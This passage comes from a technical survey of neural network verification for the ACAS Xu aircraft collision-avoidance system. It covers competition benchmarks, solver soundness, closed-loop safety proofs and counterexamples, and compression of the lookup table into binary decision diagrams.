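| 3 | If the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, the network doesn't give COC | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 4 | If the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying away more slowly than the ownship, the network doesn't give COC | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network gives strong right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
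| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the network gives COC | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50.1 |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the network never gives a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left, the network gives COC or weak left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11.1 |
| 9 | If an intruder is nearby, the network gives strong left even though the previous advisory was weak right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 27.7 |
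| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the network gives COC (for a different network and region than property 6) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

Reluplex checked 171 combinations of property and network. It proved that the property held in 130, found violations in 36 and timed out on 5. The 166 completed checks took about ten days of computing in total.

The violation of property 8 was a real error. The solver found an encounter in which the network contradicted the table. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations of property 2 arose because the networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory. After a turn, they may therefore rank COC last even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, so the mistake was in the property. It is easy to write a plausible property that a good system doesn't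 satisfy, and some of the ten fail even on the table itself.

Katz and his co-authors also tested local robustness, a property that needs no knowledge of collision avoidance. A network is $\delta$-locally robust at an input $x$ if it gives the same advisory for every $x'$ with

$$\max_i |x_i - x'_i| \le \delta.$$

The tests used five values of the distance $\delta$ around each of five arbitrary input points for one network. Around one point, the advisory could change within a distance of 0.05 but not within 0.025. Around another, it never changed within 0.1, but proving this took 14,560 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for 0.01. Larger regions are harder to verify because more units can be either active or inactive within them. This also helps explain why the check of property 7, which covers its network's entire input space, timed out.

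### The same queries in 2025 and 2026

The ten properties became a standard benchmark. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, uses 186 instances: properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a limit of 116 seconds per instance, which keeps the total time for the set just under six hours.

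The table shows how many of the 186 instances the leading tools solved in 2026 and the previous year (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

| Tool | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 185 | 186 |
| Vibecheck | – | 186 |
| NeuralSAT | 186 | 183 |
| nnenum | 186 | 183 |
| CORA | 183 | 184 |
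| NNV | 110 | 177 |

The tools that solved the whole benchmark agree that 139 properties are proved and 47 violated. The number of violations is not the number of errors in the networks. Most violations concern property 2, and the benchmark also includes 15 combinations that the original study left out. In six of these, the networks must not give COC for a close intruder, although the aircraft have at least a minute before they lose vertical separation. COC may well be the right advisory in that situation.

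Reluplex took 50 hours to check property 6, and three tools can now do it in under two minutes, at least 1,500 times faster. Better hardware explains some of the difference, since the three leading tools in 2026 all ran on a machine with a graphics processor. But nnenum solved all 186 instances in 2025 without a graphics processor.

The best tools now rely on branch and bound. They first compute rough limits on the outputs over the whole region, much as DeepPoly does. If the limits are too loose to decide the property, they divide the region or split on a unit and try again on each part. A graphics processor can handle many parts at once. Dividing the region works well for ACAS Xu because the networks have only five inputs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that looks for counterexamples and computes limits without splitting, solved only 92 of the 186 instances.

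The benchmark can therefore no longer separate the best tools. Some other networks are still hard to verify. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, while the largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million. The best tool solved 63% of a set of 60 instances with image-recognition networks, which were chosen partly for their difficulty.

Until 2026, the competition's file format couldn't express properties that compare two networks or two evaluations of the same network. Katz and his co-authors had wanted to use such comparisons to prove global robustness, the requirement that similar inputs always produce similar outputs, but they succeeded only for small networks. The new format allows these properties, and the 2026 competition included two new sets of 50 ACAS Xu instances called "isomorphic" and "monotonic". The names suggest comparisons between equivalent networks and between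 ordered inputs.

### Why a proof may fail for the deployed program

Most verification tools analyze an ideal network without the rounding errors of the program on the aircraft. In that program, even the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0 because $10^8 + 1$ rounds to $10^8$, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1.

This problem affected the 2025 competition, where the organizers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They therefore scored the results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. In the main part of the competition, they counted 62 incorrect answers under strict scoring and 495 with the tolerance. The count rose mainly because they accepted more counterexamples, each of which could contradict another tool's claim that no violation existed.

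A tolerance can also lead to conflicting results. If a property holds only by a very small margin, one tool may correctly prove it while another finds an input that counts as a violation only because of the tolerance. In 2026, the organizers therefore required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the specified region. A counterexample whose output misses the condition by up to 0.0001 still earns points but no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and his co-authors acknowledge that the results in borderline cases still depend on the software and processor that run the network.

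The solver can also be wrong. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would be at least ten times slower. After every 5,000 steps of a certain kind, it measures the accumulated rounding error and, if the error exceeds one millionth, recomputes its equations from the original ones. The researchers acknowledge that this increases confidence but does not guarantee a correct result.

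Ordinary programming errors are another risk. In the 2026 competition, a late bug in the tool Agate invalidated its counterexamples and contributed to 955 incorrect answers. Vibecheck, which solved every ACAS Xu instance, raises a different question about trust in solvers because its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

The competition can check a claimed violation by running the network, but it has no similar check for a claim that a property holds, so it accepts such a claim unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for instance, samples inputs and searches for the most extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it may report that the property holds, although its developer describes these answers as unsound. In 2026, it gave this answer for 115 ACAS Xu instances and received full points for all of them. Agreement among several tools that use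 different methods is better evidence, but it is not a proof that an outsider can check.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

A proof-producing verifier records why each part of its search failed, so that a much simpler program can check the result. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for solvers that, like Reluplex, combine linear constraints with splits.

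The proof is a tree. Each branching point is a split, and each end point contains a set of multipliers that turn the constraints into an obvious contradiction. In the small network, the solver had to show that no input between −1 and 1 produces an output of at least 1.5. In the case $x \ge 0$, the equations are

$$y - f_1 - f_2 = 0, \qquad f_1 - x = 0, \qquad f_2 = 0.$$

With a multiplier of 1 for each, they add up to $y - x = 0$. But $y$ is at least 1.5 and $x$ is at most 1, so $y - x$ is at least 0.5. In the case $x \le 0$, the equations $f_1 = 0$ and $f_2 + x = 0$ replace the last two, and the sum is $y + x = 0$, which is impossible for the same reason. The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every input and that the sums are right. It can do this with exact fractions, regardless of how the solver found the multipliers.

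Farkas' lemma, a result from linear programming, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The solver also has to justify the facts it derived from the bends, such as $f_2 = 0$ when $x \ge 0$. It records many more of these facts than it needs. In the example, it might also have recorded that $f_1$ is at most 1, which neither contradiction uses.

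Such unnecessary facts make proofs very large. Isac and colleagues remove them by working backwards from each contradiction and keeping only the facts it depends on. Their best method reduced the average proof size by 37–82%, depending on the benchmark, and the time needed to check them by 30–88%. Verification itself took 7–20% longer. The organizers of VNN-COMP don't yet require such proofs, but hope to eventually.

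With a checked proof, nobody has to trust the solver, which may have rounding errors, bugs or AI-written code. However, the proof still applies only to the ideal network. To extend it to the program on the aircraft, developers also need to bound that program's rounding error and prove the property with a large enough margin to cover it.

### The dispute over what the properties establish

Katz and his co-authors present their proofs as guarantees that simulation can't provide. They are right for the regions the properties cover, because a proof that the network never gives COC in a region applies to every input there.

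Damour and colleagues object that the ten properties aren't linked to the standard for collision avoidance and therefore can't support certification. Requirements-based verification starts from a specification, whereas Katz and his co-authors chose properties that express general expectations, such as that the system doesn't order unnecessary turns and that regions with the same advisory contain no stray alerts. The standard was published three years later, so they could hardly have used it, but that doesn't make their list more complete.

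The input ranges show how little of the space the properties cover. Property 7 covers every combination of distance, angles and speeds for its network, so its ranges can serve as the whole. The share that property 3 covers is

$$\frac{300}{60{,}760} \cdot \frac{0.12}{2\pi} \cdot \frac{0.0416}{2\pi} \cdot \frac{220}{1100} \cdot \frac{240}{1200} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-8},$$

or about one part in 40 million. Property 4 requires the intruder's heading to equal the ownship's exactly, so its region has no volume at all. Properties 1 and 2 cover about 0.02% of the space. Among the others, only property 7 covers more than about 0.1%.

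Properties 5 to 10 apply to only five of the 45 networks. Only properties 1 to 4 constrain the other 40. Property 1 limits the cost of COC and property 2 prevents COC from being the worst choice, but neither determines which advisory has the lowest cost. In each of these 40 networks, the properties therefore restrict the choice of advisory in at most one 40-millionth of the input space.

Volume is an imperfect measure, since a small region may contain many of the most dangerous encounters. But a network can satisfy the properties and still fail in those encounters. Of the ten properties, only 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 apply to the network for $\tau = 0$ and a previous advisory of COC. A replacement for that network would satisfy all five if it gave strong right whenever the intruder was within 2,000 feet and COC otherwise, with a low cost for COC at long range. If two aircraft approach each other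 head-on at 980 and 960 feet per second, they cover the last 2,000 feet in about one second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship less than 30 feet to the side, far short of the 500 feet needed to avoid an NMAC.

Satisfying the ten properties is therefore not enough for safety, and the accepted violations of property 2 show that a network can be acceptable without satisfying them all. Damour and colleagues are right that this list can't serve as a specification. Their objection doesn't apply to the proof method, which they use themselves. Their box check also consists of open-loop properties, one for each box, but they took each property's conclusion from the table.

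## Whether the networks keep aircraft apart

A proof of an open-loop property covers one advisory at a time, but an encounter can last a minute or more. Each advisory changes the ownship's heading, and the new heading changes the network's next input. Closed-loop safety is the absence of collisions when network and aircraft motion act on each other over time. Let $s_t$ be the state of both aircraft at second $t$, $a_t$ the advisory, and $w_t$ everything the system doesn't control, such as the intruder's turns. Then

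$$a_t = N(s_t, a_{t-1}), \qquad s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t, w_t),$$

where $N$ stands for the networks and $F$ for the motion of the aircraft. The system is safe if no permitted starting state and no permitted sequence of $w_t$ ever leads to an NMAC.

Sensible advisories can still fail to keep aircraft apart, as an invented encounter shows. Two aircraft start 6,400 feet apart and fly straight at each other at 400 feet per second each, so they would meet after eight seconds. The table shows how far the ownship has moved sideways at the end of each second if it turns strong left throughout, and if it switches to strong right halfway.

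| Second | Strong left throughout | Shift (ft) | Strong left, then strong right | Shift (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 10 | left | 10 |
| 2 | left | 42 | left | 42 |
| 3 | left | 94 | left | 94 |
| 4 | left | 167 | left | 167 |
| 5 | left | 260 | right | 240 |
| 6 | left | 374 | right | 292 |
| 7 | left | 507 | right | 323 |
| 8 | left | 660 | right | 334 |

The aircraft pass about 665 feet apart with the constant turn, but only 334 feet apart with the reversal, which is an NMAC. Yet all eight advisories are strong turns, so the system never breaks a rule against giving COC to a head-on intruder. Eight seconds of strong right would have worked as well as eight seconds of strong left. The table's penalty for reversals discourages them but doesn't rule them out.

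### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran tried to prove closed-loop safety for the 45 ACAS Xu networks over their whole operating range, with ownship speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds of 0 to 1,200. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory instantly and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Real conditions are much harder, but the system should at least be safe under these favourable ones.

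Each encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. Either they stay at the same altitude, so $\tau$ remains zero and only five networks are used, or $\tau$ decreases by one each second.

The set of possible starting states is huge, while the set of NMACs is small, so Bak and Tran worked backwards:

1. They put the intruder at the origin, flying east, and divided all possible NMACs into pieces: four squares of 500 feet for the ownship's position, 11 ranges for its speed, 12 for the intruder's speed and 240 for the ownship's heading. With five advisories and two vertical cases, this makes 1,267,200 pieces.
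2. For each piece, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. At a fixed turn rate, one second of motion is a linear function of positions and velocities, so it can be reversed exactly.
3. They ran the networks on these earlier states to see where the system would really have given the advisory in question, and discarded the rest.
4. They repeated this until no states were left or the aircraft were out of range.

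Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the network, so that step 3 needed only a finite number of evaluations. This state quantization resembles Jia and Rinard's input quantization, but it rounds the positions from which the system calculates the network's inputs.

If the search runs out of earlier states for every piece, the rounded system is safe. If it reaches a state out of range, that state is the start of an encounter that ends in an NMAC under the rounded system. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If the original system avoided the collision, they halved one grid spacing and searched again. They proved that this process ends with either a safety proof for the rounded system or a collision under the original one.

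The proof would still not quite rule out NMACs, because Bak and Tran checked for them only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second can pass through a 500-foot circle between checks.

### Collisions with the original networks

The attempt to prove safety usually failed within a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. The search found cases where aircraft collided under the rounded system, and the original networks also produced near mid-air collisions (NMACs) when Bak and Tran replayed those cases.

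In one encounter, the ownship flies at 114 feet per second and a much faster intruder, at 1,100 feet per second, approaches from behind.

| Second | Distance (ft) | Advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61,462 | COC |
| 7 | 54,540 | weak right, for 47 seconds |
| 54 | 7,604 | strong right |
| 58 | 3,418 | weak right |
| 60 | 1,299 | strong right |
| 61 | 254 | NMAC |

Without the system, the intruder would have passed safely behind the ownship and to its right, about 4,260 feet away, according to a calculation from the published starting state. Instead, the networks turned the ownship right by almost 90 degrees, into the intruder's path. Bak and Tran point out that the usual measure of collision risk can hide such cases. It compares the number of NMACs with and without the system, so a system can do well on average and still cause collisions.

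In another encounter, the networks order a weak right turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but an NMAC follows 56 seconds later. Bak and Tran suggest that the ownship, at 140 feet per second, was too slow to get away, and that a longer range might help. Their trace indicates instead that the ownship had enough time but turned the wrong way. If it had flown straight on, the closest distance would have been 493 feet, barely an NMAC. A weak left turn from the same second would have kept the aircraft about 2,750 feet apart.

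A third encounter contains a reversal like the one in the invented example. The ownship has been in a weak left turn for 86 seconds, with an intruder closing in from behind at 390 feet per second. Then the advisory changes to strong right, and 16 seconds later the aircraft are 471 feet apart. If the ownship had continued its weak left turn, the intruder would have passed at a distance of about 700 feet. At the moment of the switch, the bearing to the intruder jumps from −179.3 to 179.4 degrees. These are almost the same direction but at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause.

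Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran sampled starting states uniformly from the operating range and ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, they found an average of 17 NMACs per batch, or one in 88,000 encounters. With $\tau$ counting down, they found an average of only 0.07 per batch. These rates don't describe real traffic, which isn't uniformly distributed. Almost all the NMACs at equal altitude involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, with average speeds of 133 and 998 feet per second. The simulations produced none with an intruder slower than 928 feet per second, though the backward search found the one at 390.

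### Where the system was safe

Since most collisions involved a slow ownship, Bak and Tran restricted its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and proved that the rounded system is safe in that range. The proof covered 3.7 million pieces on a finer grid and took about 32 minutes. The proof failed for ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. After refining the grid, they found a marginal NMAC with the original networks at 964 feet per second. The aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when they lost vertical separation.

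This safe range has little practical value. A speed of 1,000 feet per second is 592 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise, and the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds only up to 600 knots. The proof also applies only to the system with rounding, so an operator relying on it would have to install the rounding step too.

In a comparison with earlier work, Bak and Tran set the ownship's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, and proved the rounded system safe in 60.6 seconds. Low speed alone therefore doesn't make the networks unsafe. The danger seems to come mainly from intruders much faster than the ownship.

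### What "early prototype" means

Bak and Tran submitted their paper as *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu NNCS is Unsafe* (NNCS stands for "neural network control system") and published it under a narrower title, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

The narrower title is more accurate because the networks approximate the prototype's table, which probably differs from the standardized ones. Bak and Tran also used each network's best-scoring advisory directly, whereas the complete system first applies online costs to the scores. Their counterexamples show that these 45 networks are unsafe under the stated assumptions, but not that the standardized system is unsafe or that networks trained on its tables would be.

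The results aren't evidence that the standardized system is safe either. Networks trained on the new tables could contain similar errors even if they performed well on average in simulation, as the prototype's networks did. Checking for such errors would require repeating the search on the new networks, which should be feasible.

### Forward proofs for the simplified systems

Three years earlier, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) had proved closed-loop safety for networks trained on HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. The proof worked forwards from the start of an encounter and over-approximated both the networks and the motion of the aircraft.

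They divided the input space into small cells. For each cell $c$, the verification tool ReluVal determined the set $A_c$ of advisories that the network can give somewhere in it. The analysis then assumes that the network may give any of these advisories anywhere in the cell. For each advisory $a$, the researchers calculated a region $R_{c,a}$ that contains every state the aircraft can reach within a second. They treated every cell that overlaps this region as reachable:

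$$\mathcal{R}_{t+1} = \bigcup_{c \in \mathcal{R}_t}\; \bigcup_{a \in A_c} \{\, c' : c' \cap R_{c,a} \neq \emptyset \,\}.$$

They also added cells at the edge of the sensing range at every step, because an intruder may appear at any time. If the set of reachable cells stops changing and contains no NMAC, the system is safe for all time. Every real encounter stays within the reachable cells, so the over-approximation can't miss an NMAC. But it can also include NMACs that could never happen, so finding one doesn't prove the system unsafe. Bak and Tran's search, by contrast, produces an encounter that anyone can replay.

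For VerticalCAS, 653,600 cells were enough for the proof, and ReluVal took 5.5 processor hours. The proof assumes that the intruder flies level and that the ownship's acceleration stays within 5 feet per second squared of its expected value. With an allowed deviation of 6 feet per second squared, an NMAC became reachable.

HorizontalCAS was harder to verify because turns make the motion nonlinear. Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the networks to take the intruder's position as x and y coordinates instead of distance and bearing, since this gave tighter bounds. ReluVal needed 227 processor hours for the 74.1 million cells. They proved that the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart, provided that the aircraft using the networks turns at exactly the assumed rates and the intruder flies exactly straight. The assumed strong turn was 3.5 degrees per second, slightly faster than the 3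 degrees per second in ACAS Xu.

The proof covers one pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder. The method could not establish safety when the speeds were equal, so the proof doesn't cover the later open-source version of HorizontalCAS, which uses equal speeds.

Bak and Tran chose the same pair of speeds, 200 and 185, for their 60.6-second proof. The proof ran on 128 virtual processors, so it took at most 2.2 processor hours, about a hundredth of ReluVal's time, even though the ACAS Xu networks are larger. But Bak and Tran had changed the system by rounding its inputs, while Julian and Kochenderfer's guarantee applies to the networks without rounding.

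### Reducing closed-loop safety to single decisions

Closed-loop safety can be proved without following encounters second by second. The proof requires knowing, for every state, which advisories leave a way to avoid a collision afterwards. If the system always picks one of those advisories, it can never manoeuvre itself into a state where a collision is unavoidable. Tools like Reluplex can check whether it always does so, which is an open-loop question.

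In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer, Jeannin and a colleague applied this idea to an early version of VerticalCAS. They built on a formal analysis of vertical advisories by Jeannin and others. An advisory is "safeable" if, after the ownship follows it for one second, a reversal or a stronger advisory can still prevent an NMAC. For each of nine networks, Julian and colleagues searched for states in which the network gives an advisory that isn't safeable even though another advisory would be.

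The boundaries of these regions are curved because altitude changes with the square of time under constant acceleration. Reluplex can handle only straight boundaries, so the researchers replaced the curves with line segments that made the unsafe regions slightly larger. They split the regions into 42,032 queries, which took 11 hours to run on nine threads. Reluplex found counterexamples for 3,957 of the queries, or 9.41%. (The paper gives 9.14%, apparently with two digits swapped.) In about two thirds of the counterexamples, the network gives COC.

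Some of these are plain errors, where the network gives COC just before a collision. Many others lie at the boundary between "climb" and "descend". In some situations, climbing is safeable only above a certain point and descending only below it, so the network would have to switch at exactly that point, and an approximation will always be slightly off. The researchers therefore proposed checking only states in which at least two advisories are safeable. A lookup table would probably fail the original test too, because it can only switch halfway between grid points.

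Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, developed the approach further. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proofs about systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. It allows a researcher to prove that a control envelope, a rule that permits certain actions in each state, prevents collisions for an unlimited time. The network then only has to stay within the envelope:

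$$\text{Inv}(s) \;\rightarrow\; \text{Allowed}(s, N(s)) \qquad \text{for every state } s.$$

Here $\text{Inv}(s)$ means that the envelope's guarantee holds for state $s$, and $\text{Allowed}$ means that the envelope permits the network's choice. The guarantee also applies to any network that satisfies this condition. Envelopes for ACAS X already existed, so Teuber and his co-authors could reuse them.

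Their tool also handles curved boundaries, which the 2019 study had to approximate. The tool combines a fast approximate search with exact reasoning wherever the approximation suggests a violation. For vertical collision avoidance, the researchers proved the networks safe for unlimited time in some scenarios. In others, they found the networks unsafe and listed every region of unsafe advisories. Developers could use this list to retrain the networks or build a fallback controller. The controller would resemble a safety net, but it would correct only unsafe advisories rather than every deviation from the table.

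### Following whole groups of encounters

Other researchers have analysed the original ACAS Xu networks by following many encounters at once. *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) uses star sets, which describe a whole group of states by linear constraints. The effect of a ReLU network or a fixed-rate turn on a star set can be computed exactly. But a set has to be split when its states receive different advisories, and large sets soon break into too many pieces. The researchers examined selected scenarios with two tools, NNV and nnenum, and concluded that such analysis was becoming more feasible.

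The scenarios were small. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) reports that a follow-up study by the same group allowed only a few hundred feet of uncertainty in position around specific test cases. According to Christensen and colleagues, the follow-up concluded that no existing tool was both complete and scalable. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) also analysed these networks forwards, for specific scenarios with small sets of starting states.

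*Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers* (Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues) combines nnenum with Verse, a library that calculates how a system's state evolves. Nnenum determines which advisories are possible, and Verse calculates the resulting positions. But Verse uses simulations to estimate how much a small change in the starting state affects the flight path. This estimate is correct only with high probability, so the result is weaker than a proof.

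To help others measure progress, Sheikhi and Bak proposed eight benchmark problems. The easiest vary only one quantity, such as the intruder's starting position, while the hardest, T8, varies both speeds, the intruder's position and its heading. The researchers ran a million simulations of each. With an intruder that flies straight at the same altitude, the collision rate ranged from 0.6% to 0.0004%, and T8 had 0.0008%. (A caption describes the figures as collisions per million simulations. They must be percentages, because a million simulations can't contain 0.0008 of a collision.)

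Sheikhi and Bak believe that verifying T8 is beyond current tools. A known collision already refutes the claim that all encounters are safe. Mapping which encounters are safe is harder and remains an open problem.

Their paper lists a set of networks for $\tau = 40$ where Bak and Tran list $\tau = 50$. This raises a small doubt about one of the earlier counterexamples, the encounter at 964 feet per second, because its trace switches between networks as if 50 were correct. If the right value is 40, that encounter needs to be rerun. The three collisions at equal altitude aren't affected because they use only the networks for $\tau = 0$.

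### Is the network or the table at fault?

None of the studies above ran the table on the encounters where they found the networks unsafe. The table might have led to the same collisions, so the fault may lie in the compression or in the table's policy.

In the encounter where the intruder approaches from behind, the table may give COC when the intruder is 54,540 feet away, which would make the network's answer an error. But the table's scores come from a model in which intruders may turn, so moving to the right may have the best expected outcome there, even though it leads to a collision with an intruder that flies straight. The reversal is more likely to be a network error. Bearings of −180 and 180 degrees are the same direction, so a consistent table has the same scores for both, but they are far apart as inputs to a network, which may give different answers.

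Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen simulated an encounter that led to a near midair collision (NMAC) with the table but not with the network. This shows that the table doesn't prevent all collisions, but it doesn't explain the ones Bak and Tran found.

Even a perfect copy of the table might fail a closed-loop proof. The table may allow a small collision risk to avoid unnecessary alerts, while the proof must rule out every collision, however improbable. When Julian and Kochenderfer wanted HorizontalCAS to tolerate less precise turns, they lowered the penalty for alerts, computed a new table and trained new networks on it. These networks alerted more often and passed the stricter test. The improvement therefore came from changing the policy rather than copying the old one more accurately.

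Anyone who has the prototype table could easily make the missing comparison. The run must start from the same initial state and let the table control the ownship throughout, because the flight paths diverge after the first different advisory. A one-minute encounter takes about 60 lookups. If the table avoids the NMAC, the compression caused it, and a safety net that restores the table's advisories would prevent it. If the table also leads to an NMAC, a network that matched the table exactly would too. Bak and Tran's search could also run directly on the table, since it only needs the controller's output for a given state.

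### What a closed-loop proof needs besides the network

Developers can check whether a network agrees with the table using only the table and the network. A proof of closed-loop safety requires models of the aircraft, the pilot, the sensors and the intruder, including how fast the aircraft turns and whether its pilot reacts. The proof may no longer hold if one of these models changes slightly.

The effect of an advisory depends on how the aircraft is modeled. The first HorizontalCAS networks lost their guarantee when Julian and Kochenderfer allowed turn rates to vary slightly. The retrained networks tolerated deviations of 0.2 degrees per second. Real aircraft also need time to bank before they turn, so Sheikhi and Bak provide a second version of their benchmark with a simulated F-16, which has 16 state variables.

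NMACs became reachable in VerticalCAS when pilots could take up to three seconds to respond. Suppose the intruder is just above the ownship and the system advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb. Once the ownship has climbed above the intruder, the system reverses its advice, and the pilot may again respond a few seconds late. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the guarantee with an online cost that prevents the system from reversing its advice more than once.

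Sensor errors caused a similar problem in HorizontalCAS. When the researchers allowed position errors of up to 5% of the distance, many cells contained both strong left and strong right advisories, whatever the previous advisory had been. The analysis therefore could not rule out the system alternating between them until the aircraft collided. Julian and Kochenderfer suggested the same remedy, or a heavier penalty for reversals, but did not prove that it works here. The calculations also took about a hundred times as long.

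The risk of collision depends most on how the intruder is assumed to behave. In Sheikhi and Bak's hardest problem, collisions were 50 to 75 times as frequent when the intruder turned constantly as when it flew straight, although the lower rate rests on only about eight collisions. A faster intruder that deliberately steers towards the ownship can always force a collision, so any proof of safety has to exclude some intruder behaviour. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* instead assigns probabilities to what the intruder may do and puts an upper bound on the probability of an NMAC, for networks based on VerticalCAS.

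## Compressing the table exactly, and checking the table itself

When aircraft collide in a simulation of the networks, the cause may be the networks or the table they imitate. Boniol and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by compressing the table without changing any advisory. They stored the advisories of their five tables in binary decision diagrams, which together occupy less than 12 MB. They also used the diagrams to check the ten published properties on the table itself, and reported that four fail for at least one previous advisory.

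### How a binary decision diagram works

A binary decision diagram represents a function whose inputs and output are each 0 or 1. To evaluate it, a program starts at the top, tests one input at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches an output. Boniol and colleagues illustrate this with the function

$$f(x,y,z) = (x \wedge y) \vee (y \wedge z),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". The output is 1 if $y$ is 1 and at least one of $x$ and $z$ is also 1.

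A complete decision tree for this function has seven tests and eight end points, but many of them are redundant. If $x$ and $y$ are both 1, for example, the output is 1 whatever $z$ is, so there is no need to test $z$. Removing such tests and merging identical parts turns the tree into a diagram. If the program tests $x$ first, then $y$, then $z$, four tests remain, because it needs a different test of $y$ for each value of $x$. If it starts with $y$, three are enough:

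| Test | If 0 | If 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $y$ | output 0 | test $x$ |
| $x$ | test $z$ | output 1 |
| $z$ | output 0 | output 1 |

For a given order of the variables, every function has exactly one fully reduced diagram. Bryant (1992), in *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, notes that a program can therefore easily test whether two functions are equal by comparing their diagrams. It can just as easily test whether a condition can ever be true, because the diagram of a condition that is never true is just the output 0.

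### From table entries to diagrams

Boniol and colleagues number the grid values of each variable and write the numbers in binary. The distance and the two angles take six bits each, and $\tau$ and the two speeds take four each, so 30 bits identify a state in any one table. For each advisory, they build a diagram that outputs 1 in the states where the table gives that advisory and 0 in all others.

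The diagrams stay small because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory. The researchers take advantage of this by numbering the grid values in Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ in only one bit. Suppose an advisory applies only at positions 3 and 4 of a variable with eight values. In ordinary binary, these are 011 and 100, which differ in every bit, so the diagram needs five tests to recognize them. In Gray code, they are 010 and 110, so the diagram can ignore the first bit and use two tests to check that the others are 10. The paper doesn't compare the two codes on the real tables, so it is unclear how much memory Gray code saves there.

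The order of the bits greatly affects the number of nodes (tests). For the table with strong right as the previous advisory, the researchers' initial order led to 902,180 nodes. A search program then found an order with 483,638. This order starts with the leading bits of the distance and the angles, and ends mostly with bits of $\tau$. Boniol and colleagues infer that $\tau$ has little influence on the advisory and that training separate networks for different values of $\tau$ may not have been the best way to divide the table. Restarting the search from the new order gave almost the same order, which they took as a sign that it is close to optimal. This is weak evidence, because a search that improves an order step by step can get stuck even if a much better order exists.

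The researchers verified that every state belongs to exactly one of the five advisories, so they could leave out the largest of the five diagrams. A state that belongs to none of the other four must have the missing advisory. They then translated the remaining diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C code and compared the program's answers with every entry of the tables. The program matched the tables at every grid point, which the networks do not. This comparison is the most important check because it would also reveal an error in the translation.

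### Memory and speed

Each of the five original tables, one per previous advisory, takes up 944 MB. The corresponding diagram takes up 1.8 MB if the previous advisory is a weak turn in either direction, 2.7 MB if it is COC, and 2.8 MB if it is a strong turn in either direction. The table below adds the alternatives from earlier sections.

| Representation of all five tables | What it stores | Memory |
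|---|---|---|
| Original tables | scores | 4,720 MB |
| Array with three bits per state | advisories | 177 MB |
| Networks with safety net (rough estimate) | advisories | 89 MB |
| Binary decision diagrams | advisories | 11.9 MB |
| 45 networks alone | approximate scores | 2.4 MB |

The diagrams are about 400 times smaller than the original tables, but much of the reduction comes from discarding the scores. The plain array, which also omits the scores, is already 27 times smaller than the tables, and the diagrams are 15 times smaller than the array. They fit easily within the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues considered small enough for existing avionics.

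To compare speeds, Boniol and colleagues evaluated 10 million random states with strong right as the previous advisory.

| Processor | Network, average | Diagram, average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop (Intel Core i7) | 1.6 µs | 0.45 µs | 3.5 |
| BeagleBone Green | 514 µs | 7.4 µs | 70 |
| BeagleBone X15 | 72 µs | 2.9 µs | 25 |
| RISC-V board | 279 µs | 5.4 µs | 52 |
| Kria KR260 | 199 µs | 3.1 µs | 63 |

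The diagrams are plausibly faster. Finding the advisory takes at most 128 tests (30 state bits and two selection bits for each of four advisories), while a network performs about 13,000 multiplications.

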